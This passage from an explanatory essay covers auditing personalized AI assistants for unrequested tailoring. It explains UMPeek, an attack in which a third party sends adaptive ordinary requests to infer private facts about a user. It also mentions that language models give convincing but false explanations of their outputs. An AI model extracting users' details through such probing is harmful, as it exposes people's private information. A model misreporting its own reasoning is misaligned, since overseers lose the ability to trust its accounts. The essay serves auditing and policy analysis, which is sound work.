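An outsider with no access to a model's internals or stored memories can still learn a good deal about its user from the assistant's behavior. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with UMPeek, a privacy attack described in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*. The attacker is someone the assistant deals with on its user's behalf, such as a supplier, who sends ordinary requests and never asks about the user.

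If the attacker asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet and the assistant suggests vegetarian places, UMPeek treats this as a hint that the user is vegetarian. It repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then switches to another task that doesn't specify a diet, such as arranging catering. If the assistant chooses vegetarian food again, the hypothesis gains support, but if it orders steak, UMPeek drops it.

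Li and colleagues tested UMPeek on an agent with three different memory systems, allowing up to 16 follow-up requests. Its F1 score for recovering facts about the user was 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier method. Most of the improvement came from how it chose its requests. In a smaller comparison, UMPeek scored 0.651 when it chose each request based on earlier answers and 0.281 when it used a fixed list of about the same length.

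UMPeek also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. Li and colleagues loaded each service with invented histories, confirmed that it had kept 20 particular facts, and allowed three requests per fact. UMPeek averaged 0.50 and the best competing method averaged 0.18, though their margins of error overlapped on Google's service.

An auditor could use the same method on test accounts, without the developer's cooperation, to learn which stored facts influence an assistant's choices. The method would make mistakes, since only about 63% of the claims it accepted in the smaller comparison were correct. A bigger problem is that UMPeek counts a detail only if it changes a recommendation or an action, and discards passing mentions and differences in style. Ruth and Daniel got the same recommendation, so UMPeek would probably find nothing wrong.

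The auditor could adapt UMPeek by treating the main reason the model gives as a choice. The auditor might use a test account with Ruth's history to ask about statins, then a flu vaccine, then making a will. If the model led with her children every time, but didn't lead with children for an otherwise similar user who had none, the auditor would have evidence that the model habitually tailors its arguments to the user.

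Better audit tools of this kind would also help attackers. In Li and colleagues' tests, UMPeek still recovered much of the information when defences were applied to individual responses. Stricter controls that took earlier requests into account reduced the leak but made the assistant less useful to its own user. Auditors can protect real people by using invented histories, but publishing the method would let attackers use it too.

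### Records, and what users could see

A simple log of the memories in each input would help with every other method. If the log for Ruth's answer has a memory about her children, the auditor knows which memory to test. If it doesn't, the assistant either mentioned them by chance or got the idea from something else in its input.

A log can show which memories a system retrieved, but not whether they affected the answer. To find out, the auditor has to remove memories and ask the question again. In Dash and colleagues' sample, ChatGPT accounts with any memories held about 32 entries each. Removing them one at a time and generating 200 answers for each version, plus 200 with the full list, takes 6,600 answers for one question. Even this can miss an effect. If one entry mentions the school run and another a child's birthday, removing either one still leaves evidence that the user is a parent,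 so the auditor has to remove related entries together.

Asking the assistant how context shaped its reply is easier than running a replay. OpenAI's rules require its models to answer that question fully and accurately, but a model may be unable to. Chen and colleagues built their dashboard partly because earlier research had found that language models give convincing but false explanations of their own outputs. Newer models may do better, but an auditor should still check their explanations against a replay.

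Showing users more information doesn't necessarily help them judge an answer. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked people to design an emotional support chatbot by writing its instructions. Some saw a chart that used a small model's internal activity to predict traits such as empathy and sycophancy. Participants' own estimates differed from the internal readings on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, so people may need help estimating them. But the chart increased participants' trust in the chatbot without changing how they revised their designs.

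That chart described the chatbot's personality, not its picture of the user, but a panel headed "memories used" could similarly make Ruth trust her answer more without helping her assess it. Showing her the answer she would have received without her history would be more useful. She can approximate this by switching memory off and asking again, although any two answers will also differ by chance.

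### What EU law requires

The most directly relevant law is the European Union's AI Act. Article 5 bans harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

The ban on manipulation applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Ruth's answer almost certainly falls outside the ban, since it contains nothing false and the drug is probably good for her.

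The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. It could protect the ChatGPT user who relied on the assistant because they had little money and doctors were hard to reach. It doesn't cover a fear of failure, even though a persuader could use one.

Unintended tailoring isn't automatically exempt. Both bans cover effects as well as objectives, and under the Act's preamble a provider need not intend significant harm. But it is arguable whether "purposefully manipulative" covers a technique that a model picked up in training and nobody chose. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't contain that phrase, so it may fit unintended tailoring better. Most everyday tailoring would still not meet the threshold of significant harm, whatever anyone intended.

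Enforcement has recently become more serious. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission announced it would begin enforcing the bans and the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office shares the work with national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor. A further ban, on systems that create intimate images without consent, took effect on 2 December. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the rest of Article 5.

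Providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of harmful manipulation, and they can show that they are doing so by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and includes personalised targeting among the means. An influence campaign fits that description well. Advice to one patient about a statin doesn't, but routine tailoring by an assistant with hundreds of millions of users might, if it pushed them all in the same direction. A provider could therefore reasonably include unrequested tailoring in its risk assessment, though the Code doesn't clearly require this.

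The Code also requires providers to assign responsibility for such risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power. This gives an auditor somebody to question, but assigning the roles doesn't determine which tests the company should run.

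The AI Office's new powers could help with the tests. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them, order corrections and impose fines. With access to a model, the office could run replays on invented user histories. Real histories would be harder to obtain because they belong to people with rights under data protection law.

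Individuals can also complain to the office about suspected violations within its authority. Since August, chatbots have had to inform people that they are talking to an AI, but Ruth wouldn't learn from that notice why her answer mentions her children, and she is unlikely to complain about a choice she can't see.
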